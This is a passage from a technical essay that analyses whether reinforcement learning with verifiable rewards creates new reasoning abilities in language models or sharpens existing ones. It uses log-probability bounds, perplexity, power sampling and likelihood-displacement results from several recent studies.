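One should also expect low perplexity from any model that concentrates on its base model's likelier outputs, whether or not this helps it answer correctly. Sampling the base model at a low temperature produces text with lower perplexity under the unaltered model, but it can also reduce the chance of a correct answer if the necessary token is the less likely one, as an earlier example showed. Low perplexity is still evidence against some possibilities. If the trained model had begun to reason in an unfamiliar notation, its solutions would probably have had high perplexity under the base model.

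### A ratio that does bound the base model's success

Comparing the two models' probabilities for the same response gives more information. For a response $y$ by the trained model, let

$$L(y)=\log P_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)-\log P_{\text{base}}(y\mid x),$$

and let $\bar L$ be the average of $L$ over the trained model's correct responses to the problem. If $M_{\text{RL}}$ and $M_{\text{base}}$ are the two models' correct masses, then

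$$M_{\text{base}}\;\ge\;M_{\text{RL}}\,e^{-\bar L}.$$

This is because the base model's total probability on correct solutions is at least $M_{\text{RL}}$ times the average of $e^{-L}$, and that average is at least $e^{-\bar L}$. If the trained model solves a problem 80% of the time and $\bar L$ is 3 nats, the base model must solve it at least about 4% of the time. A small $\bar L$ would establish what Yue and colleagues wanted to show. Their perplexity test can't provide this bound because it uses only the base model's probabilities.

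A large ratio shows very little. Suppose that at 329 places the base model is equally likely to use either of two wordings that don't affect correctness, and the trained model always picks the same one. Then $L$ is 228 nats, even if the two models solve each problem equally often.

The number 228 comes from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of agents, which are models that act over many turns and receive a reply from their environment after each one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues scored both single actions and whole trajectories on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The trained agent's actions had an average negative log-probability of 12.20 nats under the model from before reinforcement learning, compared with 10.25 for the untrained agent's own actions. The paper describes these as per-token figures,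 but its formula adds up the values for all the tokens in an action. The researchers must have measured the sum, because 12.20 nats per token would be worse than picking tokens at random from the model's vocabulary.

The trained agent's actions were thus about seven times less likely than the untrained agent's, on a geometric average, and the two distributions overlapped a lot. Over whole trajectories, the cumulative log-ratio reached about 228 nats for the trained agent's successes and 26 for the untrained agent's. Zhu and colleagues suggest that each action was plausible for the untrained model, but that it could not reliably produce a whole sequence of them. This may well be true, but the 228 nats can't show it, because they include the reasoning text as well as the actions, and much of the change could be in wording.

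The smaller figure suggests that the sampling settings also inflated the ratios. If trajectories come from $P_{\text{base}}$, the average of $P_{\text{RL}}/P_{\text{base}}$ over all of them can't exceed 1, so a ratio of $e^{26}$ or more should occur at most once in about 200 billion trajectories. But the untrained agent's successes had an average log-ratio of 26, probably because the agents sampled at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.9, while the probabilities came from the unaltered models. Low-temperature samples from the untrained model already resemble what a sharpened model would write.

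### Where agents differ from single answers

The results from repeated attempts are more persuasive. Zhu and colleagues found that the trained agents stayed ahead as they increased the number of attempts to 128, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that base models catch up on single-answer problems. The advantage depended on how many turns the agent could take. These are the shares of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved within eight attempts, with a quarter of the maximum turns and with all of them:

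| Task | Before, ¼ of turns | After, ¼ of turns | Before, all turns | After, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT (programming) | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL (databases) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

With few turns, training brought no benefit. Zhu and colleagues also placed the trained and untrained versions in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained version chose better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the grid situations. When they inserted an error first, it chose better in 67.3% of the programming situations and 65.7% of the grid situations. It then finished the programming task 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the untrained version, and the grid task 51.3% of the time,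 against 38.6%.

So the untrained model could already recover from mistakes, but it did so less often. Training seems to have made this existing skill more reliable, which then let the agents solve some long tasks that they had previously failed in all 128 attempts. By the $3/k$ rule, 128 straight failures are still consistent with a success chance of about 2% per attempt. The experiment shows that training extended what the agents could do within a stated number of attempts, but not that the untrained model was unable to solve the harder tasks.

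### How many tokens does training change?

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B write solutions to AIME problems, then compared each version's next-token probabilities with the base model's at every position to find where they differed. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 0.69 when they have no outcome in common. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the version trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for the version trained with the more conservative SimpleRL recipe. The divergence was largest near the start of a response, which often determines the approach, and rose slightly again at the end.

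Even where the two models clearly differed, the trained model's most likely token usually already ranked high under the base model. It was among the base model's top three tokens more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. About 5% of these tokens had a probability below 0.01 under the base model for DAPO, and almost none did for SimpleRL.

Meng and colleagues then had the base model write responses, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two models differed enough. With the SimpleRL version, changing about 38 tokens per response, fewer than 4% of the total, raised the base model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 8% to the trained model's 25%. When they did the reverse, inserting about 29 of the base model's tokens lowered the trained model's accuracy to about 8%. The DAPO version had improved more, and raising the base model's accuracy above 44%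 with its tokens took about 280 changes per response.

Zhang and colleagues, who studied the "Alright" opening, found much the same with a smaller model. They substituted the trained model's token only where the two models' most likely tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on their 120 AIME problems rose from 10.00% to 18.44%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain from training. Using the base model's most likely token at those positions, after the same opening word, gave only 14.74%. The benefit therefore came largely from the trained model's particular choices, and much less from making the base model use its most likely token.

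These experiments help explain the perplexity result. If a trained model agrees with its base at 96% of positions and picks a plausible alternative at most of the others, its responses will have a low perplexity under the base. But the few changes can still combine into a response that the base model would almost never produce. If 38 replacement tokens each had a probability of 0.3 under the base model, the chance of sampling all 38 would be about 10⁻²⁰. For the DAPO version, if 5% of the 280 replacements had base probabilities below 0.01, those 14 tokens alone would lower the log-probability by at least 64 nats.

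That calculation still covers only one path, and the base model might reach the answer by another. The changes also affect much more than the replaced tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, responses with replacements averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248, although the base model still wrote 96% of the text. The small number of changed tokens shows where training acts, but not how much it extends what the model can do. Meng and colleagues themselves say that the rare cases where training promotes very unlikely tokens may be important.

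### Sharpening a base model without training it

If RLVR only sharpens the base model, a researcher might get the same results by sharpening it directly. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with the power distribution, which gives each complete response a probability proportional to

$$P_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha>1.$$

With $\alpha=4$, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. No answer key, reward or training is involved, so any improvement must come from the base model's own probabilities.

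Sampling at a temperature of $1/\alpha$ looks similar but sharpens each token separately, without accounting for what can follow it. In an example adapted from the paper, a model chooses between two first steps. Step A has a probability of 0.4 and only one possible continuation. Step B has a probability of 0.6 and two equally likely continuations, so each complete response through B has a probability of 0.3. With $\alpha=4$, low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴, so it picks A 16% of the time. The power distribution weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 2 × 0.3⁴, so it picks A 61% of the time, because the single most likely complete response goes through A. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, since a likely step may lead only to continuations that are each unlikely.

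Nobody can compute the power distribution over all possible responses, so Karan and Du sample from it approximately with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of text. The algorithm picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version. When the rewriting uses the base model at temperature 1, it accepts any version with a higher probability and accepts a less likely one with probability

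$$\left(\frac{P_{\text{base}}(y'\mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}.$$

With $\alpha=4$, a rewrite that is 1 nat less likely has a 5% chance of acceptance. After several rounds, the model adds another block and the process repeats over the longer text.

Karan and Du report that this method nearly matched GRPO, a standard RLVR method, on MATH500. It could beat GRPO on programming and on a test of general helpfulness, both outside the GRPO models' training, which was on mathematics. They also report that repeated attempts stayed varied and that results over many attempts were better than with RLVR. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler for the same distribution that is 7 to 40 times faster and does as well or better in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. It too reports that success kept rising with more attempts after the trained models had stopped improving.

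Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results when they tested Karan and Du's method on other models, with $\alpha=4$ and a limit of 8,192 tokens per response:

| Test | Base model | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.10% | 73.45% | 84.37% |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B | 75.98% | 78.53% | 89.26% |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.15% | 49.65% | 59.27% |
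| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 10.00% | 9.58% | 23.13% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 20.00% | 16.67% | 26.67% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 9.58% | 13.75% | 22.92% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 20.83% | 20.42% | 26.25% |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from RLVR. On the harder AIME problems it brought no consistent gain, and in the one case where it helped, always taking the most likely token did about as well. Power sampling also did not widen the range of problems solved. With eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 400 of the 500 MATH500 problems with power sampling and 408 without it.

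Different models may explain part of the disagreement. Karan and Du's models included Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can complete more than half of the MATH500 problems from memory, and a method that favours likely text would also favour memorized solutions. Zhang and colleagues' baseline sampled at temperature 0.6, so it already included some sharpening. The sampler also seems to work less well on long responses. On the AIME, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

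Power sampling can also fail when the probability of a correct solution is split among many wordings. Suppose the correct solutions to a problem have a total probability of 0.6, spread evenly over 1,000 texts, and ten wrong solutions have a probability of 0.01 each. All other texts are much less likely. Ordinary sampling is right 60% of the time. With $\alpha=4$, the wrong solutions become about 770 times as likely as the correct ones in total, because each wrong text is more likely than any single correct one. RLVR rewards correct answers however they are worded, so it can make all 1,000 more likely. The failure of power sampling on the AIME is therefore evidence against one kind of sharpening, and RLVR may still work by making solutions that the base model already had more likely.

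### What would count as a new ability?

Li and Liu propose a way to decide between bringing out an ability and creating one. They start from a common form of reinforcement learning, which maximizes the expected reward $R$ minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for the KL divergence from the base model. The best possible solution is

$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

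where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. They call this a free-energy view because physics has a formula of the same shape, in which systems favour states of low energy. Here a high reward plays the part of low energy.

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the formula multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, a base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would solve it 96% of the time after training. Accuracy can therefore rise sharply even though training has only reweighted responses that the base model could already write. All correct responses become more likely by the same factor, which can't exceed $1/M_{\text{base}}$, where $M_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's chance of success. In this example the limit is 6.9 nats. Reweighting of this kind could produce a 228-nat change like the one in the agent study only if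 the untrained agent's chance of success was below 10⁻⁹⁹. Real training evidently changes much that the reward doesn't require.

Li and Liu call the change after reinforcement learning elicitation if it makes accessible behaviour more reliable, and creation if it brings behaviour within practical reach for the first time. If a rare solution turns up when the base model is sampled more, making it more common is elicitation, however much accuracy improves. Creation becomes more plausible when success depends on a long series of unlikely steps. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can take part in creation, but they attribute the creation to what accompanies the reward, such as a search over partial solutions, feedback on intermediate steps, tools, or interaction with an environment.

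The formula does less to settle the dispute than it may seem to. Zhu and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.001. Taken literally, the formula then multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1000}$, or about 10⁴³⁴, enough to make a practically impossible solution almost certain. Some methods, including DAPO, use no penalty. In practice, training is limited because it has to sample a success before it can reinforce one. But training also changes the model, so a solution that was practically impossible to sample at the start may become merely rare after a few hundred steps on easier problems, and training can then reinforce it. A sequence of small reweightings can therefore lead to solutions that the base model could not practically produce.

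Zhu and colleagues cite reports that prolonged reinforcement learning extends the range of single-answer problems a model can solve, and other work that attributes such gains to the model combining existing skills in new ways. In the overtraining study described at the start, training only on harder problems also raised pass@256. Yue and colleagues' result may therefore reflect common training recipes more than a limit of reinforcement learning itself.

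Whether training created an ability in such cases still depends on how much sampling the base model is allowed. The rare solutions and the long chains of unlikely steps that Li and Liu describe both have low total probability, and enough attempts would produce either. Anyone who claims that training created an ability should therefore report the number of attempts and turns, and the sampling settings, with which the base model failed.

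## What does reinforcement learning do to the likelihood of solutions the model did not write?

Suppose a base model can write three correct solutions to a problem, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and everything else it writes is wrong. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities to 0.85, 0.02 and 0.01, which raises accuracy from 35% to 88%. A researcher who used the third solution as the reference would see its probability fall fivefold, a drop of 1.6 nats in log-probability, and might conclude that training had damaged the model's skill.

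The score dropped because the reference's share $r$ of the correct mass $M$ shrank. Training raised $\log M$ by 0.92 nats but lowered $\log r$ by 2.53. Scoring all three solutions and averaging the changes would still miss the improvement, because two of the three became less likely and the average change is −0.59 nats. Adding the three probabilities does show the improvement, but only because the example has so few correct texts.

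If any correct solution is acceptable, the narrowing does no harm on this problem, and the trained model does better at every number of attempts.

### How can training make a correct solution less likely?

The ideal form of RLVR described in the previous section makes every correct solution more likely by the same factor. If it removed the wrong responses entirely, the three solutions would have probabilities of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, so the reference would become almost three times as likely. Wu and colleagues derive the same formula but also suggest that this reweighting can make rare correct solutions less likely and reduce the total probability of correct solutions. The formula rules out both effects. If correct solutions lose probability in practice, the cause must be some difference between real training and the ideal form.

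Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, blame on-policy sampling, which means that the model learns only from responses it writes itself. A simplified model shows the effect. Give each complete response its own score, and let a softmax turn the scores into probabilities. If response $i$ is correct and has probability $\pi_i$, an average update raises its score in proportion to

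$$\pi_i\,(1-M).$$

The factor $\pi_i$ appears because training can reward a response only after the model writes it. For the three solutions, the pushes are 0.130, 0.065 and 0.0325.

Since probabilities add up to 1, a response becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average over all responses. If the wrong responses are spread over many texts that are each unlikely, that average is about 0.034. The third solution's score rises by slightly less, so it loses probability from the first update, even though training rewards it every time it appears. As the first solution becomes more likely, the average rises and the second solution starts to lose probability too.

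Penalizing wrong responses can also lower the probability of a correct one. Suppose a correct solution has a probability of 0.10 and two wrong ones have 0.60 and 0.30. One large update against the 0.30 response lowers it to 0.11, but the more likely wrong response rises to 0.81 and the correct solution falls to 0.08.

In a real model, all responses share the same parameters rather than having separate scores, so rewarding one solution may also raise the probability of similar ones. The calculation shows that a correct solution can lose probability while accuracy rises, but it doesn't show whether a particular reference solution will.

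### Does learning one problem hurt another?

Shared parameters also connect different problems. When a small update rewards or punishes a response $y$ to problem $x$, the log-probability of a solution $y'$ to another problem $x'$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,A\;\nabla\log P(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla\log P(y'\mid x').$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $A$ is positive for a response that did better than average and negative for one that did worse. The product of the two gradients is positive if parameter changes that make one text more likely also make the other more likely. If it is negative, rewarding $y$ makes $y'$ less likely. Nguyen and colleagues call it negative interference when learning some problems lowers the probability of correct solutions to others.

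Computing these products for a whole language model takes a great deal of compute, so they tracked the log-probabilities directly. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a small Llama model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before training, each base model wrote four responses to every problem, and the researchers recomputed the log-probabilities of these same responses as training went on. The log-probability of the correct responses declined. Average accuracy on four test sets rose, but pass@256 dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling.

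The decline in log-probability is weaker evidence of lost skill than it looks. For a single problem, take the average change over correct solutions that the base model wrote at temperature 1. It equals

$$\log\frac{M_{\text{RL}}}{M_{\text{base}}}-D,$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over correct solutions, measured from the base model's side. $D$ is never negative, and the first term can't exceed $-\log M_{\text{base}}$, which is 1.05 nats for a problem the base model solves 35% of the time. Harmless changes in wording can make $D$ much larger than that, as with the log-ratios in the previous section. Almost any training that changes how a model writes will therefore make the base model's old solutions less likely, even on problems it now solves more often.

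Nguyen and colleagues ran a more relevant test. They picked pairs of checkpoints from the same training run and compared the change in the log-probability of correct test solutions with the change in pass@128. The two changes were strongly correlated on the four test sets. But log-probability and pass@128 both tend to fall as training continues, so checkpoints further apart would usually show a larger drop in each, whether or not one causes the other. Comparing only pairs separated by the same number of steps would be a better test.

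On a subset of MATH500, the model's perplexity on the base model's responses rose during training whether the responses were right or wrong, although it was higher for the correct ones. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's new responses fell steadily. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training concentrates the model's output on the responses the base model already gives the highest probability, correct or not.

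They call a related pattern "winner-take-all". Accuracy improved on problems whose correct solutions already had low perplexity under the base model, and fell on problems whose solutions started with higher perplexity. This is some evidence that a solution's score is informative about individual problems, which the forecasting studies in the earlier section did not provide. However, the base model wrote the scored solutions itself, so they lack the differences in style that a human-written reference would bring. The pattern may also arise simply because easy problems have both predictable solutions and more successes to reinforce.

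### When the lost solutions matter

The study describes one loss that clearly involves more than wording. The Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes solve a problem by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, and the models used code less and less as training went on. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, code was initially more accurate, and the trained models did worse on problems suited to code.

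A reference solution written in code would have become less likely, and in this case the drop would have reflected a real change in which problems the model could solve by sampling. That doesn't necessarily mean the model forgot how to write such code. If latent skill includes whatever can be elicited from the model, a test of it should also ask the trained model for code explicitly and check whether its old solutions come back.

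To reduce the losses, Nguyen and colleagues designed a training method called SELF. It learns only from problems on which the model's most likely answer is wrong, and it penalizes the model for giving a low probability to the base model's responses. These are the results on Minerva, with pass@1 first and pass@256 second:

| Model | Base model | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8% / 70.7% | 24.0% / 65.1% | 23.1% / 68.8% |
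| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11.6% / 66.9% | 29.4% / 60.7% | 30.4% / 71.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3% / 49.3% | 15.8% / 50.7% | 17.0% / 57.4% |

SELF gave a higher pass@256 than GRPO on all three models, at about the same pass@1. It also kept the old correct solutions more likely, as its penalty trains the model to do. Since SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, we can't tell from the table whether keeping the old solutions likely preserved pass@256. Chen, Zheng and colleagues also got a better pass@256 by training only on harder problems, which suggests that the choice of problems may explain a good part of SELF's gain.

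The usual safeguards against drastic change do little to limit changes in the likelihood of solutions the model no longer writes. Nguyen and colleagues found that violations of the limit on how much each update can change a token's probability stayed stable on the training batch but grew steadily on the fixed set of old responses. The common KL penalty is also weak here because it averages over what the trained model writes, so a base-model solution that the trained model has stopped writing hardly enters the average.

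### Traces from other models

Wu and colleagues scored solutions before and after a long run of reinforcement learning on the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. They first gave each model 8,192 attempts per problem. They then sorted the problems by which model had solved them and measured both models' perplexity on reasoning traces. Each cell shows perplexity before and after training, with the number of problems in that group in brackets:

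| Solved by | Traces written by | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base model | Base model | 1.36 → 1.60 (3) | 1.47 → 1.84 (3) | 1.30 → 1.50 (26) |
| Only the trained model | Trained model | none | none | 1.52 → 1.32 (3) |
| Neither | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.82 → 2.20 (4) | 1.75 → 2.15 (7) | 1.62 → 1.94 (46) |
| Neither | Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.76 → 14.91 (4) | 6.05 → 9.76 (7) | 5.98 → 9.55 (46) |

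A later version of the paper has somewhat different figures for the first two groups, but perplexity changes in the same directions. It rises from 1.70 to 2.12 on the AIME 2024 problems that only the base model solved, and falls from 1.65 to 1.38 on the OlympiadBench problems that only the trained model solved.

For the problems that neither model solved, Wu and colleagues take the higher perplexity on outside traces as confirmation that RLVR can't give probability to fundamentally new kinds of solution. They add that differences in language and format between Claude and DeepSeek also affect the figures. But the rise in perplexity doesn't show whether training made the model unable to produce a kind of reasoning, because neither model could ever have sampled a 1,000-token trace at these perplexities.

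The traces by DeepSeek-R1 are a special case, because the base model had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. This probably explains why they were so much more predictable to it than Claude's traces for the same problems. Reinforcement learning then made the model's writing less like DeepSeek-R1's. On AIME 2024, its average response shrank from 16,363 tokens to 7,786. A model that writes half as much will probably assign less probability to the tokens where DeepSeek-R1 starts another check, which would raise the perplexity of a long trace even if the model had become better at mathematics.

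Other training recipes make responses longer. Wu and colleagues also measured a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose average response to the same problems grew from 1,247 tokens to 6,908 after training with DAPO. That model might well assign a lower probability to a short human solution than before, because the solution ends where the model would now continue. Accuracy rose in both cases, from 31% to 46% for the model whose responses got shorter and from 18% to 51% for the one whose responses got longer.

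In the first two rows of the table, each model assigns its own traces a higher log-probability than the other model does, as one would expect of any two models that differ. On OlympiadBench, the gap is about the same size in both directions. The trained model scores 0.143 nats per token lower than the base model on the base model's traces, and the base model scores 0.141 lower on the trained model's. Wu and colleagues read the small 0.141 gap as a sign that the new solutions came from the base model's rare outputs. That may be right, but a predictable text can still be practically impossible to sample, which is also a weakness of the perplexity test by Yue and colleagues.

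Selection makes the rows harder to compare. The researchers chose the problems in the first row because the trained model had failed them, and scored traces from the model that had succeeded. Several groups also contain only three or four problems, and the groupings are not very stable. The later version counts two AIME 2024 problems that neither model solved, while the earlier version counts four.

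The table leaves out problems that both models solve, such as the 600 in OlympiadBench, which would be the most useful comparison. If perplexity on DeepSeek-R1's traces rose by about 0.19 nats per token on those problems, as it did on the unsolved AIME 2024 problems, the cause would almost certainly be a general change in how the model writes. If it stayed flat or fell, the interpretation by Wu and colleagues would be much more convincing.

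### Success and likelihood under different rewards

Final answers offer a cleaner test, because they are short and leave little room for style. Kwiatkowski and colleagues let a model write its own working and then measured the log-probability of the reference answer. They trained two small models on two sets of mathematics problems with several rewards. One reward was the usual right-or-wrong check, and another was the log-probability of the reference answer itself. They also fine-tuned each model to give the answer directly, without any working. Each cell shows the success rate at temperature 1, then the answer's log-probability in nats per token:

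| Model and problems | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Log-probability reward | Fine-tuning without working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH | 10.8%, −4.21 | 41.4%, −2.63 | 34.7%, −0.79 | 10.0%, −0.97 |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 5.2%, −4.92 | 28.5%, −2.77 | 18.0%, −0.83 | 5.1%, −1.01 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 16.6%, −2.19 | 55.4%, −2.11 | 44.2%, −0.44 | 12.0%, −0.69 |
| Qwen 3B, DeepScaleR | 11.0%, −2.57 | 38.6%, −3.55 | 25.8%, −0.59 | 6.5%, −0.76 |

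With the right-or-wrong reward, success at least tripled in every row, but the log-probability rose clearly only for Llama. It hardly moved for Qwen on MATH and fell for Qwen on DeepScaleR. Fine-tuning without the working made the reference answers much more likely but left success about the same or lower. Ranking the trained models by log-probability would therefore put the least successful method well ahead of the most successful one.

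Style can't be the main reason here. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that a right-or-wrong reward hardly distinguishes between giving the correct answer a probability of 0.01 and giving it none, because the model fails almost every time in either case. The log-probability is much more sensitive to such differences. If training lowers the correct answer's probability on a hard problem from 0.01 to 0.0001, the success rate on that problem drops by about one percentage point and the log-probability by 4.6 nats. A few confident mistakes can therefore outweigh large gains on other problems in the average log-probability.

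Such a drop still matters for latent skill. With 100 attempts, the model would have solved that problem 63% of the time before training and 1% of the time afterward. Pass@1 barely changes, so the log-probability would be the better warning here.

The one fall in the table is uncertain because these log-probabilities come from a single working per problem and so, as explained earlier, are probably too low. With 32 workings, the figure for the trained Qwen model on DeepScaleR is −2.38 instead of −3.55. The paper gives no 32-working figure for the model before training, so the answers may not have become less likely once we count all the ways of reaching them. The other rows still show that success and log-probability don't rise together.

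The comparison between the two rewards also depends on how the model picks its tokens. When Qwen always took the most likely token on MATH, it scored 56.8% after training with the log-probability reward and 55.9% with the right-or-wrong reward. At temperature 1, the log-probability reward did 11 points worse. A model trained on log-probability keeps some probability on several plausible answers, which makes it less prone to confident mistakes but also less often correct when it samples from all of them.

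### Preference training had the same puzzle

Researchers had met falling likelihoods before RLVR became common. In direct preference optimization (DPO), training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that people or another model preferred and one that they rejected. The loss depends on how much more the preferred response $y^+$ has gained than the rejected response $y^-$, compared with the starting model $P_0$:

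$$\log\frac{P(y^+\mid x)}{P_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(y^-\mid x)}{P_0(y^-\mid x)}.$$

If the log-probability of the preferred response falls from −50 to −60 nats and that of the rejected one falls from −52 to −90, the margin between them grows by 28 nats and the loss decreases, even though the preferred response has become about 22,000 times less likely.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The paper considers it benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, such as a paraphrase of the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse responses, which may even have the opposite meaning. The catastrophic kind can occur even when training uses a single prompt and one-token responses, so it doesn't require long texts or variations in wording.

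*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred and rejected responses both became less likely after DPO, on test data as well as training data. It attributes much of the effect to the fact that the two responses in a pair are often similar. When two texts share most of their content, making one less likely tends to make the other less likely too.

In the three-solution example, the displacement is benign because the reference's lost probability went to another correct solution. Qwen's shift away from code was partly harmful because the method it came to favour was worse on some problems. Unlike DPO, RLVR samples the model's current responses and checks them, so if probability moves to wrong answers on a training problem, the reward falls and training can correct the shift. This doesn't protect problems outside the training set, or those the model never solves in its sampled attempts.

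### What can one infer from a change in the score?

For one reference, the change in log-probability is the change in $\log M$ plus the change in $\log r$. A fall is therefore compatible with any change in the model's chance of success. In the opening example, the reference's log-probability fell by 1.6 nats while accuracy rose by 53 percentage points, and a model that had lost the ability to solve the problem could show the same fall. A fall lowers the guaranteed minimum for the success rate, but for a long solution that minimum was already practically zero.

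A rise doesn't establish an improvement either, and we can often calculate the most that higher accuracy could contribute to it. If the base model solves a problem 5% of the time, $\log M$ can rise by at most 3 nats, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. If the reference rises from −300 to −200 nats, at least 97 of the 100 nats must come from $\log r$, meaning that the model's correct solutions have become more like this one. If the base model never solved the problem in 1,024 attempts, the limit is unknown and may be much larger, so a big rise could reflect a real gain, though the score alone wouldn't show that it did.

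An unchanged likelihood is just as ambiguous. If the third solution stays at 0.05, accuracy could be 90% (if the first rises to 0.80 and the second falls to 0.05) or 5% (if the other two fall to 0).

The change in a correct solution's log-probability is more informative when compared with the change for a wrong solution in the same style, the baseline described earlier. Suppose the log-probability of a correct human solution falls by 40 nats during training, and that of a matching wrong solution by the same author falls by 60. Most of the fall is then probably because the model has moved away from that author's way of writing, and the correct solution has gained 20 nats relative to the wrong one. If the correct solution had fallen by 60 nats and the wrong one by 40, there would be more reason to suspect a loss of skill and to use compute to sample that problem again.
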